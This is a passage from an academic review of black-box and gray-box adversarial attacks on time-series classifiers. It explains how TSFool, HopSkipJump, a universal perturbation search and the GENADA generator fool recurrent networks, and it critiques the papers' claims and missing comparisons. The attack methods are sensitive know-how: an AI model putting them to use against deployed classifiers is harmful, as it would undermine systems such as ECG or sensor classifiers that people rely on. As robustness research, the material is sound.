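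Kroll (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, compared three classifiers built on encoders that learn from unlabelled series. Each was trained on data that the target had not seen and then served as a substitute for all three. The substitute that shared the target's design ranked as the strongest over 128 datasets for only one of the three targets.

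### Modelling a recurrent classifier from its outputs

Wang, Du and colleagues designed TSFool specifically for recurrent classifiers. Their claim that recurrence prevents an attacker from computing the gradient directly is overstated, because the six gradient-based attacks in their own comparison raised the LSTMs' error rates to between about 70% and 84%. TSFool builds a model of the target but doesn't use it to compute gradients.

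The model is a weighted automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states with certain probabilities. To build it, the attacker records the class probabilities the target gives after each time step and groups similar ones into states. The attacker also divides the range of possible measurements into narrow intervals. For each interval, a table E records how often a measurement in that interval moved the target from one state to another. The automaton then classifies a series of n measurements by multiplying:

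class probabilities = s · E₁ · E₂ · … · Eₙ · C

Here s gives the starting state, Eᵢ is the table for the interval that contains measurement i, and C converts the final state into class probabilities.

The attacker looks for series that the automaton classifies correctly and the target misclassifies. For each one, the attacker finds the most similar series of the same class that the target classifies correctly, then moves it towards the misclassified one until just before its label changes. A little random noise should then change the label. The target's own outputs guide these steps, so errors in the automaton matter less than errors in a substitute's gradient would.

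Whether this is a black-box attack depends on the target. Some recurrent networks return an answer after every time step. Others accept series of any length, so the attacker can send the first measurement, then the first two, and so on. Doing this for the 100 test series in ECG200, each with 96 time steps, would take 9,600 queries. If the target accepts only complete series of a fixed length, the attacker needs access to its hidden states, which is why Wang, Du and colleagues call the method "gray-box".

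TSFool had an average success rate of 87.76% on the ten datasets. This is not comparable with the rates for other attacks, because TSFool alters only selected series and makes several noisy versions of each, while the others had to alter every test series. It also needs correctly labelled data and some series that the target already misclassifies.

### Direct search using only labels

An attacker can fool recurrent classifiers without a substitute, an automaton or any scores. In the same comparison, HopSkipJump, which searches along the target's decision boundary using only its labels, reached an average error rate of 83.17%. This average understates the attack's success, because reversing every answer of a two-class classifier only produces an error rate equal to its original accuracy. The results on two datasets with two classes are consistent with such a reversal. The LSTM for ECG200 was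 right 74% of the time before the attack and wrong 74% of the time afterwards, and on GunPoint both figures were 93.33%.

These results are much better than those of BlackTreeS on recurrent networks, but HopSkipJump had an easier task. It could produce any wrong class and had no fixed perturbation budget, while BlackTreeS had to produce one of eight classes within a budget. HopSkipJump was also slow, taking about 12 seconds per series compared with 0.02 for TSFool.

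Kroll tried a direct search for a single perturbation to add to every series in a dataset. The program starts with random perturbations, combines them, and keeps a new one if it changes more of the target's labels on a set of sample series. After many generations, it adds the best perturbation to every test series without querying the target again. Of the attacks Kroll ranked, this was the strongest on one of the three classifiers and the weakest on another, so the success of an attack that needs no substitute can still depend heavily on the target's design.

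### A generator trained on the target itself

*GENADA* advises attackers without access to the target's gradient to train a substitute on the same data as the target, ideally with a similar architecture, but doesn't test this advice. Its method trains a generator to produce perturbations in one pass. The paper calls the setting black-box because the attacker has no access to the target's weights or gradients.

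That is true only after training. To train the generator, the researchers send altered series through the target, compute the loss for the wrong class, and pass the gradient back through the target to the generator, which requires full access to the target's weights. They acknowledge this in a later section and offer a second version, in which the generator learns to reproduce stored perturbations. But they made those perturbations with the target's gradient too. They suggest that an attacker could store the results of a black-box attack instead, but they did not try it.

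The paper also reports that the attack works when the generator and the target have different architectures. This differs from transfer between classifiers because the generator learned from the target itself. An attacker could make the method black-box by training the generator through a substitute, as Karim and colleagues did with LeNet-5, but would then have to choose the substitute's architecture.

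The results support the suspicion that standard gradient attacks can make recurrent networks look safer than they are. Against an LSTM that classified household electricity use, the iterative version of the fast gradient sign method changed 11.3% of the predictions. The single-step version changed 36.1%, and a generator applied repeatedly changed 67.4%. The 67.4% is from the best of several generator designs, and an attacker would have to test them on the target to know which to use.

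### Comparisons made only for images

For time series, the closest equivalent to Juuti and colleagues' five-by-five comparison of digit classifiers is the set of EEG pairings, which are all between convolutional networks. None of the studies described here trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer substitutes on the same target's outputs and then compared how well their attacks transferred.

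Image researchers have also tested architecture prediction, robust substitutes and attacks on several types of network at once. These time series studies include no such tests, although an attacker who doesn't know whether the target is recurrent or convolutional could try combining both types.

A fair comparison between substitutes and direct search is also missing. Ding and colleagues used one unnamed substitute design and only targeted attacks. The transfer test in *TSFool* used series altered in advance, without querying the LSTMs. A fairer test would give both methods the same recordings, number of queries and perturbation budget, and count the queries used to train the substitute.
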